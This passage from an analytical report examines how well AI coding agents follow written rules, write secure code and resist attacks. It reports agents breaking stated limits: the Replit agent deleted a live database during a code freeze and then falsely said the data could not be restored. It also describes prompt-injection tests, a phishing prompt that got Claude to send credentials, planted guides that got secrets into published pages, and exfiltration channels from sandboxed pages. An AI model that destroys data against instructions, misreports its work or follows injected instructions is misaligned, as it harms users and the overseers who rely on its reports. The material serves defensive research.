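Mean compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions scored near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Some of this split arises because the typical instruction had only three relevant commits, and an instruction with a single commit can score only 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% scored 0% or 100%.

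The scripts may be a bigger problem. One of the researchers examined 94 of them and found that 27 did not correctly test the instruction. A common error was to treat an example, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A script with that error would probably report a violation in every commit. Many other scripts reported compliance whenever they found no evidence either way. Either error makes a script repeat the same verdict, so part of the split between "always" and "never" may come from the scripts. The two errors also push the mean in opposite directions, and Voria and colleagues could not determine the net effect.

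The study also didn't compare these agents with agents that lacked the instruction. An agent told to write TypeScript in a project already written in TypeScript would probably do so anyway. The 59.8% therefore measures how often the agents' work matched the rules, and the rules likely changed what they did less often than that.

If the split is real, an agent that ignores a rule will tend to ignore it from the start, so developers should be able to find the problem in a few trial runs. However, they have to test each rule separately, because an agent that obeys one rule may well ignore another. They may also need to repeat the trials when they switch agents. Copilot's mean compliance was 66.0%, against 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex, although the three agents' context files may have contained different instructions.

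### Conventions and safety rules

Most of the rules in these studies are conventions about names, formatting, tests and paperwork. Breaking one usually takes up only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A model may rightly give much more weight to "never delete the production database" than to a rule about commit message length.

Some evidence suggests that models obey prohibitions when nobody is attacking them. In *The Missing Boundary*, agents never overstepped their limits while they could still read them, and Pluto Security found that Claude generally obeyed its rules against harmful pages. The evidence from real projects is too limited to settle the question. Voria and colleagues could assess only 18 security instructions, and mean compliance with them was 58.6%, about the same as with other instructions. Agents have sometimes broken even the most serious rules, destroying data after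 users told them not to touch it. A model can also try to follow a rule about secure code and still write a vulnerability.

The studies are also limited by the models they tested. Rana and Candussio and colleagues used models with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading coding agents, partly because they needed access to the models' inner workings. None of the studies tested the strongest models now available, which may well follow rules better. But GPT-5.5's behaviour with bans is a reason not to assume that more capable models follow every kind of rule better.

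The low figures for conventions are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would leak a password. But they do show that a model can break a clear rule in its context file even when nobody is attacking it, so a developer can't assume that a rule works just because it is there.

### Turning written rules into automatic checks

Software can enforce some of the rules that agents ignore. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that converts a context file into automatic checks. A model rewrites each instruction as a self-contained rule, and a coding agent writes a small program to check whether the rule is followed. Some of these programs search the code for forbidden patterns or links between parts of the project. Others intercept commands to tools such as package managers and block the forbidden ones. When an agent fails a check, it receives a message naming the rule and can try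 again. Rules that call for judgement go to a model, which can only issue warnings.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug fixes in 12 projects. With ContextCov, 88.3% of the finished fixes contained no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the written instructions. The agent also fixed slightly more of the bugs, 57.3% compared with 53.0%. When a second model reviewed the work and gave feedback in place of the automatic checks, only 50.3% of the fixes were free of violations, a lower share than with the written instructions alone.

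The comparison is biased towards ContextCov, because the checks that graded the results had also given feedback to its agent but not to the others. Sharma also had a reviewing model grade the finished work, and it flagged no problems in 30% of the fixes made with ContextCov and 29% of those made with instructions alone. Sharma explains the similar rates by saying that the reviewer flagged other problems. That may be right, but the experiment mainly shows that an agent can satisfy a check when it receives the error message, and is weaker evidence that the code follows the original instructions better.

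How much this matters depends on how faithfully the checks reproduce the instructions. Human reviewers agreed with about 83% of a sample of the violations that ContextCov reported. Tang's automatic scoring was less accurate at first. Of the 73 failures it reported, 26 were false alarms, some caused by a forbidden word in a comment. ContextCov is also designed to interpret vague rules strictly. If a context file tells the agent to use the package manager pnpm, the system blocks three alternatives throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder. Developers can read and correct the generated checks, which they can't do with a model's private interpretation of a sentence.

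Sharma designed ContextCov for a well-intentioned agent that makes mistakes, and assumes that the project's own files are trustworthy. Sharma states that ContextCov is not a sandbox and is "not designed to prevent a malicious actor from compromising a system". Its command checks work only when a program is started in the usual way, so they do not meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor check every request.

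For the sales dashboard, the rule "never put credentials in the page" could be compiled into a check that searches the finished page for the password stored in the credentials file and blocks publication if it finds a match. The check would always catch the most likely unintentional mistake, but like any filter, it would miss a password that the model had encoded or split in two.

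## Does asking for secure code produce it?

A model can follow a rule against putting a password in a page by leaving the password out. A request for secure code is harder to follow because the model has to work out what an attacker might do. If its program lets a stranger read customers' orders, the model probably lacked information about that kind of flaw or failed to apply it, rather than disobeying the request.

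### How researchers test generated code

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 392 tasks, each describing a small server application such as a forum or a shopping cart. They ran each finished program in an isolated container and used functional tests to check that it worked. They then used exploits (working attacks) to try to make it leak data, crash or run an attacker's commands.

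A program counted as correct and secure only if it passed the functional tests and withstood every exploit. Security tests alone would be misleading, since a program that does nothing passes most of them. The models tested are now old. The best of them wrote correct and secure programs for at most 37% of the tasks, and the exploits succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

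A successful exploit proves that a program has a flaw, but a program can pass every test and still have flaws, because the tests try only a few attacks. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, therefore treat scores of this kind as an upper bound on security.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu, Ge and colleagues tested newer agents on larger projects in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026). They started from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 of them publicly reported and 35 that security experts recreated from flaws in their companies' Java code. For each one, they removed the vulnerable code and asked an agent to write a replacement. Each vulnerability had three versions, in which the agent had to replace a function, a whole file or a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what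 the code should do but never mentioned security.

The agents could not see the tests. Many of the existing tests for these vulnerabilities only searched the code for certain text, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. The researchers wrote new tests that attack the running program. They kept a test only if its attack worked on the original code and failed on the repaired code. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which do not affect how it runs, and checked that the attack still succeeded.

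| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional and secure with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

The agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent wrote code that was also secure for only 25.1%. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the working code was open to the attack. Claude Fable 5 avoided only 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three versions of the task. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model wrote code that was both working and secure.

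Every task behind these figures is set at a place where human programmers made a serious mistake, and the researchers favoured the hardest cases, so the figures don't estimate how much generated code is secure in general. Results are much better on short tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code 81.2% of the time on a benchmark of 119 short functions, without being asked for security.

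Results also varied widely by type of flaw. Across all six models in Wu and colleagues' main test, the joint success rate was 34.3% for memory errors, 31.5% for cross-site scripting and 19.4% for SQL injection. It was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something it should not, and 0.7% for flaws that reveal information to the wrong people.

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents avoid the flaws that careful programming prevents anyway. A programmer who loops over a list that might be empty will normally check for that. But nothing in a function that fetches files shows which files are off limits. One task involved LocalAI, a program that runs AI models and can load them from an address the user supplies. All six agents wrote code that would read files anywhere on the server. The official fix limits the code to the models folder, a restriction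 that wasn't in the instructions.

### What one added sentence changed

BaxBench tested whether asking for secure code helps by comparing prompts with no security reminder, a general reminder, and a reminder naming the weaknesses that its exploits would target. Following this design, Wu and colleagues added a general reminder, one sentence asking for code that met the functional requirements and was also secure. They then reran four of the models on all 450 tasks.

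The joint score rose by 21.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.9 for GLM-5.3 and 15.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, and none of the three lost more than 1.5 points on the functional tests. That is a large gain from a one-sentence reminder, and it means that the models had left in many flaws they were able to avoid. Even with the reminder, all three failed to produce working and secure code on more than half of the tasks, and about 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs remained open to attack.

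For these three models, the joint score reached about 50% on memory errors, unsafe file paths and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from stored data in a way that can let the data run commands). Scores for information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom. One likely reason is that deserialization often has a known safe alternative. In one task, the agent only had to choose the safe version of a library's loading function. In the main test, Kimi-K3 had chosen the unsafe version, then written 33 checks of its own, none of which tried hostile input. Rules about which customers may see which records, however, can't come from a library.

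DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fourth model, gained only 1.1 points from the reminder, which could easily be chance because each model attempted each task once. It also lost 3.2 points on the functional tests. When the researchers' security experts examined its failures, they found input checks that did not validate anything and code that the agent had failed to build. This suggests that the model lacked skills a reminder cannot supply. The problem could not have been predicted from its main results, because 24.5% of its working programs were secure without the reminder, the same share as for GLM-5.3. To know whether a reminder helps, a developer therefore has to try it on the model they use.

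### Knowing about a flaw and noticing it

Sun and colleagues found more direct evidence that agents overlook flaws they can recognise. They asked agents to complete code in real C and C++ projects, and varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower when the similar code was insecure. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choices, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed existing code.

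General security hints reduced this copying but did not stop it. If the company's older dashboards insert customers' names unsafely, a model building the new sales dashboard may do the same despite a reminder. Judging by the 69.9% figure, a separate review afterwards would probably catch many of these flaws. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the researchers requested reviews only of code they already knew was vulnerable, so it does not account for false alarms on sound code.

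Taking more steps does not by itself seem to make code more secure. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and had the most secure solutions, while three models took about twice as many steps and did worse. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that, among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, secure ones more often included planning, coding and testing aimed at the relevant flaw. The correlation with passing the security test was 0.47 for coding, 0.29 for planning and 0.20 for testing.

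### Specific requirements and general warnings

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, distinguishes two reasons for insecure code. The model may be unable to implement a protection, or it may fail to identify that the task needs one. Specific requirements help with the second problem. For example, "Customers may see only their own orders" gives the model a rule that it would otherwise have to infer from "be secure".

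In BaxBench's published results, naming in the prompt the weaknesses that the exploits would test raised Claude Opus 4.5's joint score for correct and secure code from 56.1% to 68.6%. Real developers don't know exactly which attacks are coming, so Vero and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit on what prompting can do.

More realistic methods choose warnings from the task description. Al Mamun and Uddin gave four open models a general security instruction and descriptions of five weaknesses that seemed relevant to each task. The average joint score rose from about 52% to 62%. It reached 72% with a system that chose the descriptions better, tested the code and asked the model to repair failures. This last step goes beyond a written request because the tests give the model evidence about its mistakes.

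A list of specific requirements can also omit the one that matters. In one of Farinha's tasks, an attacker could slow the program down with a badly formed search pattern. His tool supplied 41 security requirements, but none covered this weakness, and the program failed. It passed when the prompt named the weakness. Ranum's objection to denylists applies here too.

### How leaving out broken programs can flatter a result

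Farinha tested whether giving a model security requirements could work as well as BaxBench's specially informed reminder. His tool selected the requirements from a security manual using only the task description, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 applications with them and 28 without. Among the applications that worked, 86% resisted every exploit with the requirements, compared with 65% without. The result with the requirements was about the same as the 85% for the specially informed reminder.

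However, the requirements also reduced the number of working programs from 26 to 21. Of the working programs, 17 of 26 (65%) were secure without the requirements and 18 of 21 (86%) were secure with them, so the number that both worked and were secure rose by only one, out of 28 programs in total. The secure share would have risen to 81% (17 of 21) even if the requirements had made no program more secure and had only broken five of the nine vulnerable ones.

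The programs written with security requirements and those written without them succeeded on partly different tasks. There is some evidence that the requirements improved security. In the 17 tasks where the exploits ran to completion on both programs, four had a vulnerability only in the program written without the requirements, and none had one only in the program written with them. But a difference of four could be chance. The security tests also failed to finish on 10 of the programs written with the requirements, compared with five of the others, because the stricter programs rejected the inputs the exploits needed.

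Farinha found a clearer gain on 59 short Python tasks, where the share of programs passing every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. That figure includes programs that did not work, which can inflate it. The number of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 12 to 18, which is encouraging but inconclusive. A language model judged these tests, and it passed two programs that had not run. Farinha also designed the tool he was testing. Wu and colleagues' reminder experiment is stronger evidence because its score counts all 450 tasks, including those where the code did not work.

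### When security gets in the way of function

Some of the programs that Farinha counted as broken were only stricter than the tests expected. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used a password of five. Another refused to start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied. By his reading, such strictness explains four of the six tasks where the requirements broke a program that worked without them. Many users would want this strictness. The other two failures were ordinary bugs, including a check that rejected every valid input.

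Strict security checks can also break features that users need. Al Mamun and Uddin describe a function that stores settings such as a visitor's preferred language. A model warned about attacks on this kind of function wrote code that accepted only a single language. This blocked the attack but also rejected ordinary requests, because browsers routinely send a list of languages.

The effect of asking for secure code varies by model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added security guidelines to 105 Java tasks in *RealSec-bench*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's functional pass rate fell from 16.2% to 9.5%, or from 17 tasks to 10, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 produced more code that was both working and secure. These models are well behind current ones, and the much smaller losses in the Last Secure Code Benchmark suggest that newer models handle the trade-off better. Those losses may also have been smaller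 because its reminder included a request for working code as well as secure code.

Asking for secure code helps least when the user also asks for something insecure. Ma, Ma and colleagues tested eight models with 2,700 prompts in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, a July 2026 poster. Some prompts were vague, some left out how the software would run, and others asked for something insecure, such as storing credentials locally for convenience. Adding security guidance to the prompts helped overall. With the insecure requests, however, up to 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable, and the net gain fell to 12 percentage points.

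The 19% probably overstates the harm, because the models' answers varied from run to run and some would have become worse even with an unchanged prompt. The net gain is more reliable because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out. Ma and colleagues used code scanners and expert review but ran no attacks, so their results are not directly comparable with the benchmark scores.

Asking for secure code can reduce some security problems while adding others. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build 400 web applications, half of them from prompts that included a paragraph of specific security requirements. The paragraph cut the number of problems that scanners reported by about 35%, and serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. But the agents also installed about twice as many outside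 packages, and serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. Because the paragraph mentioned passwords and sessions, agents often added login software to applications that had no user accounts.

These are scanner reports, and many warnings about a package may not matter to the application that uses it. The extra warnings came from a few packages, and 12 applications that used alternatives had no serious package warnings. Andročec therefore suggests that prompts name the libraries to use, though he has not tested this.

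### What a sandbox does for a flawed program

Vero and colleagues ran all their generated programs in containers to protect the test computers from the exploits. The exploits still broke about half of the working programs, because a container does not change the program inside it. If that program stores passwords badly, an attacker who gets in can steal them without leaving the container.

A sandbox limits what an attacker can reach after exploiting a flaw. If LocalAI's server had access only to its folder of models, the code that all six agents wrote could not expose the rest of the disk. A limit on outgoing connections would similarly restrict a server that attackers had tricked into contacting other machines, an attack called server-side request forgery. Reminders did very little against this attack, so an enforced limit can be especially useful here.

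A sandbox only limits programs that run inside it, so a sandbox around the agent does not protect a sales dashboard that the company publishes elsewhere. Even a sandbox on the server cannot stop the dashboard from showing one customer's orders to another, because the dashboard needs access to all the orders. Someone has to decide who may see what, and the program has to enforce that rule on every request. A developer can put the rule in the prompt, then test the program by logging in as one customer and trying to open another's order.

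## Attack tests on instructions and on enforced limits

An outsider who wants to steal the database password through the sales dashboard has to get the model to reveal it and then get it out of the company. Instructions and training make the first step harder, and enforced limits mostly block the second. Security researchers have attacked both kinds of defense, and Pluto Security attacked both in a single product.

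### How often attacks steer current models

In May 2026 Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on Agent Red Teaming, a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Single attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt between them, the rate rose to 5% or 6%. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. The two tests may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

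Anthropic has since retired Agent Red Teaming because its models scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished. It now uses a benchmark developed with Gray Swan, other AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios in which attackers use hidden text to try to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Its 1,130 attacks came from participants trying to beat leading models, and the selection favoured attacks that worked on several of them.

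In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker succeeded against the model 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. In September, Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date on this benchmark. In that test, a classifier could pass a request to the older Opus 4.8 to answer instead, so the result doesn't measure Fable 5.1 alone.

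These averages conceal large differences between tasks. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − 0.969^15 ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

The reported figure is about half of that, so the successes must cluster around certain scenarios or attacks. Anthropic's coding test shows this clustering more directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 (0.56%) worked, all of them in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A company whose project resembles one of those 13 therefore faces a higher risk than the average suggests.

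The table gives results for models that reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards. The browser test had 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

| Model | Coding: successful attempts | Coding: scenarios broken | Browser: successful attempts | Browser: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
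| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |

A more powerful model can be easier for attackers to steer. Attackers succeeded in 71 browser scenarios against Mythos 5 but only nine against Sonnet 5, the less powerful model. Mythos 5 had resisted attacks nearly as well as Sonnet 5 in coding, so a good result in one setting doesn't guarantee the same in another.

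Anthropic considers these tests harsh, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. But the coding test was lenient in one way, because the attacker had practised on earlier models and its attacks were tuned to them rather than to Opus 5. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic cites, describes how attackers who adapt can get past published defences.

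Anthropic repeated the tests with additional software. One program scans whatever the agent reads for planted instructions. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier also blocks actions that look dangerous. With the scanner alone, coding scenarios broken on Opus 5 fell from 13 to 4. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5.

Auto mode cut the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero, only slightly better than Sonnet 5's 0.93% without it. But auto mode is a probabilistic filter, not a sandbox. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the attackers could adapt their attacks to get around auto mode.

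### When the user pastes in the attack

All these figures are for attacks that reach the model as data, in a web page or a file. The results can be very different when the attack is in the user's own prompt. In February 2026, in an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to run in Claude Code. The employee ran the prompt, which listed some routine setup tasks but also asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

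Anthropic explains that its models' defences are meant to detect instructions that conflict with the user's request, and here the instructions were the user's request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have done the same.

Some contractors would surely have asked why a setup task needed to send passwords to a stranger, because the action was odd even though the source of the request looked normal. A rule such as "Never send credentials to an outside address, even if the user asks" would give the model a reason to stop without having to doubt the user's identity or motives. Anthropic doesn't report testing the prompt against such a rule, so the exercise is better evidence about how much Claude trusts its users than about how well prohibitions work.

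The rule would also be awkward to apply. Developers often have good reasons to ask an agent to log in to an outside service, and the model may be unable to check whether an address belongs to the company. An attacker could present an outside address as one of the company's.

Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would have stopped the attack. Egress controls could have blocked the connection, and file restrictions could have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach, regardless of who gave the instruction. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files but denies network access by default, so it would have stopped Claude from sending the credentials but not from reading them. However, a person who pastes in a stranger's prompt may also follow emailed instructions to approve a connection or turn off the sandbox, which is another reason to leave these settings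 to an administrator.

The 24 in 25 is the success rate of one prompt, and says little about how often phishing works in general.

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the attack could reach them as data. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

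### Claude Artifacts

Claude Artifacts are web pages that Claude creates and Anthropic hosts, like the sales dashboard. Written rules govern what a page may contain, and enforced limits control who can open it and what its code can do. Pluto Security, which sells AI security services, tested both in August 2026. It benefits when readers worry about AI products, but much of its report praises Anthropic's engineering.

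Claude Code receives the written rules in the description of its publishing tool, which the software sends with every request. The rules prohibit impersonation, fabricated records, fraudulent forms and pages that target a private individual.

The rules apply to any page that would work as the real thing, even if the user supplied it or says it is only a prop or a test. They are much more carefully written than a one-line ban because they cover the excuses a user is likely to offer.

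Anthropic's server rejects any publishing request with an unrecognised field, and it makes each new page private regardless of what the agent sends. Pluto Security found no way for an agent to make a page public.

To confirm that the server doesn't check what is on the page, the testers intercepted a request on its way to Anthropic and replaced the page with another one, which the server published. They were tampering with their own connection, so a stranger couldn't easily carry out this attack. But it shows that the content rules cover only what passes through the model, and that nothing checks the page if other software alters it afterwards.

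The server also cannot check whether a person approved a page. The publishing request has a field that seems intended to record this, but its value never changed in the tests. In one session where the agent did not have to ask first, it published 28 pages without any approval prompt. Pluto Security says that Claude Code does ask in its default mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, however, Claude Code publishes a new page without asking when the page is made in response to a typed request.

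These findings apply to Claude Code, not to Claude's ordinary chat, where the rules stay on Anthropic's servers and outsiders can't read them. Pluto Security considers this a reasonable tradeoff. Attackers can't study the rules for gaps, and Anthropic can correct them within minutes, but customers have to trust that the rules are good. In chat, a person also has to turn a file into a hosted page, so the model can't publish one on its own.

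### Secrets in ten published pages

In 10 of 85 attempts, Pluto Security's testers got the agent to publish a page with made-up secrets hidden in it. The task required the agent to follow an integration guide that the testers had written as if it came from a software vendor and put on a realistic web domain. In the guide, they instructed readers to include certain local settings in the page. They wrote it in the tone of a company policy and never addressed an AI directly.

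Pluto Security says it ran the task 145 times but does not explain the 60 runs beyond the 85 attack attempts. If those 60 were ordinary runs with no planted instructions, the attack succeeded 10 times in 85, or 12%. If they were failed attacks with an earlier version of the guide, the rate is 10 in 145, or about 7%. Even if 85 is the right total, a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 20%.

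Both estimates are far above the 0.2% that Anthropic reported for single attacks on Opus 5. The difference may be because Pluto Security used a weaker model, but it gives no results by model. The request also looked harmless, which may have made the attack more likely to succeed. The agent was following a guide that the user had told it to follow and publishing to a private address, and no content rule mentioned the publisher's own secrets. This may also be one of the scenarios where successful attacks cluster, like the 13 in Anthropic's coding test.

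The agent kept the secrets out of the page in the other 75 attempts without a specific rule requiring it, which counts in favour of the model's general judgement. A useful and easy experiment would be to test how many of the ten failures a rule about credentials would have prevented.

These attacks did not deliver the secrets to anyone outside. The page was private, so an attacker would have had to wait for its owner to share it. The owner would quite likely do so if a colleague asked for a link to the dashboard, and wouldn't know that it contained secrets to remove. The company's settings determine who the page can be shared with. Pluto Security found that its account allowed sharing outside the organisation by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, this is off for companies until an organisation owner enables it, so Anthropic may have changed the default since the test.

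A successful attack of this kind is also hard to detect afterwards. Pluto Security notes that a rule applied by the model leaves no log entry when it fails. Anthropic makes a similar point about data theft in general, which the log records only as a successful, authorised request. Pluto Security advises companies to restrict agents' access to credentials.

### Why the pages may run any script

The Content Security Policy on these pages allows all inline scripts, which would be a serious weakness on an ordinary website. It also lets scripts run text as code.

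Anthropic can allow this because it treats the whole page as untrusted and leaves the page's scripts very little to steal. Each page has its own origin, separate from every other generated page and from claude.ai, where the user is logged in. This also suits how models write pages, with scripts and text together in one file.

The policy instead restricts network access by letting scripts connect and forms submit only to the page's own origin. The browser also blocks direct connections to other people's computers and denies the page access to the camera, microphone and location. Willison writes in *How Anthropic built Artifacts* that a small team made the original product in three months and that building this environment was the hardest part. Anthropic's engineers said at the time that they also relied on the browser running each site in a separate process, which protects the user's main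 session if a page is malicious.

Pluto Security tried five channels to send data out, and the browser blocked all of them. They included ordinary requests from a script, a connection that stays open, and an image whose address carries the data. A fake login page built this way could show a convincing form but could not send the passwords anywhere.

Pluto Security did not test every channel. Its list of five leaves out a script sending the browser to a different address, which a page's own CSP doesn't stop, although the surrounding page may. Still, this test tells us more than five failed attempts to steer a model would. The browser applies the same rule to every ordinary script request, however the attacker words it, so one blocked request is good evidence of how it will treat the next.

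The limits may also have become looser, since Anthropic's documentation describes a less strict version than the one Pluto Security recorded. In the documented version, pages can load fonts from Google and JavaScript libraries from five public hosts. The browser will therefore send requests to those hosts, and the address of a request can carry data. Weichselbaum and colleagues describe a different risk for ordinary websites, where attackers can use allowed hosts to get a script running, but here the attacker's script can run anyway. To steal data, an attacker would also need some way to read what the host received. Pluto Security's test does not show whether that is possible, because its page contacted only the testers' server. It cannot be ruled out, since data has left other sandboxes through approved addresses.

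Connectors, which link a page to services such as a calendar or an issue tracker, are another supervised way out of the sandbox. Pluto Security confirmed that a colleague without a calendar connection could not see the author's calendar. Anthropic says a page can also offer buttons that post messages or change records through the viewer's account if the viewer gives permission. The tests Pluto Security describes checked whose account a page can use, but they don't cover a viewer who gives a hostile page permission to post.

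### Whether a script can remove its own restrictions

Most developers who want to display generated pages don't have Anthropic's system of separate web domains. Willison faced this problem in April 2026 while building his own version of Artifacts. He wanted to put each page in a sandboxed iframe and write the CSP, which a server header normally supplies, into the top of the page.

The policy is then part of a document that the untrusted script can edit. But the browser applies the policy as soon as it reads that line, so Willison's attempts to remove it failed. The policy also stayed in force when the script sent the frame to a new page whose contents were written into the address.

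This works only if the policy comes before any code from the model. The software that displays the page should therefore insert the policy rather than ask the model to include it. Willison tested Chromium and Firefox but not Safari, so a developer with iPhone users would need to repeat the test there.

In May, Willison (2026) showed a tool with a similar design. It allows inline scripts and blocks all connections except to addresses on a list. When a page tries to reach an address that isn't on the list, the tool asks the user whether to add it. This helps because many useful pages need live data and nobody can list every address in advance. But it also brings back human approval, which Anthropic found people give about 93% of the time. The browser will enforce the list even if the user added addresses by clicking "OK" without reading.

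Willison built this tool with GPT-5.5, so a model wrote the software that confines model-generated code. The circularity is limited because the browser enforces the policy, and a person can check a few lines of policy much more easily than the pages it restricts.

### Forged pages and the purpose of a request

Anthropic's content rules prohibit fraud that a browser policy can't block. Suppose a user asks for an invoice in the name of a real supplier, with the user's own bank account on it. Once loaded, the page needs no network connection and no unusual script. The browser displays it like any genuine invoice, and the victim sends the money through a bank. Hosting may help the fraud, because the page has a secure connection and an address that belongs to Anthropic.

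Pluto Security found that the rules against such pages held up well, especially on more capable models, but published no success rates for them. Anthropic has measured a related problem, how often Claude refuses harmful requests from its own user. In September 2026 it gave models 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, such as asking for malware, ten times each. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 83.6%. Both had Claude Code's usual instructions but not the extra safeguards that Anthropic's products may have.

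The same test included 61 legitimate or borderline security tasks, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of them. A sandbox would struggle to tell these tasks from attacks, because an attacker and a company's own security team may run the same scanning program with the same network access. The difference is who owns the website and what they plan to do. A model can consider what the user has told it, but it can also be fooled, and with a refusal rate of about 90%, a determined user may get through by trying again.

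Anthropic's tests on election content show this kind of judgement. A user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 worked on the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would be just as effective outside the novel. The rule against fake pages that a user describes as props relies on the same reasoning. In another conversation, a user kept rewording a request for a list of invented campaign supporters. The model kept refusing, but in doing so it described how someone could put such a list together.

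Anthropic enforces one protection against forged pages. People outside the publisher's organisation who open a public link see a notice that the content is "user-generated and unverified". Claude.ai shows the notice in its own header, outside the frame that holds the page, so the page's scripts can't remove it. But the same notice appears above genuine invoices, so readers can't use it to identify fake ones.

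## Incidents in which agents crossed a stated limit

Agents have destroyed live data when no attacker was involved and the user had given them written rules. In three widely reported cases, the agent was working on a test version of a project but could also reach the live one.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent from Replit, whose service writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

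At the time of the deletion, the project was under a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), meaning that nothing should change. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it consisted only of Lemkin's instructions to the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, which it connects with unauthorised code changes during freezes, but it doesn't say how many came before the deletion. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

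Of the three cases, this one looks most like disobedience. A freeze forbids every change, so mistaking the live database for a test one would not excuse the agent. However, the instruction may have dropped out of the agent's input during more than 100 hours of work, as can happen when software summarises a long session. Nobody can rule that out without the full record.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results and violated his instructions. This is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible account of its motives even when it is false. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He recovered it himself, and Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered databases. According to TechTarget, Replit chief executive Amjad Masad's explanation was that the agent lacked access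 to the right internal documents.

Replit had been using one database for both development and the live app, which SaaStr admits it had not realised. Replit began to separate them within days. If the agent had held credentials for only the development database, it could have destroyed only test data.

The separation causes modest inconvenience. According to Replit's documentation, publishing an app carries over changes to tables and columns but not stored functions, triggers or access grants, so the developer has to set those up again. The agent also can't directly repair a fault in the live data. A company with paying customers should accept this readily, though it may annoy someone building a hobby project.

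Replit also promised a planning mode, in which users can discuss the app without risking changes to it. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

### A forgotten access token at PocketOS

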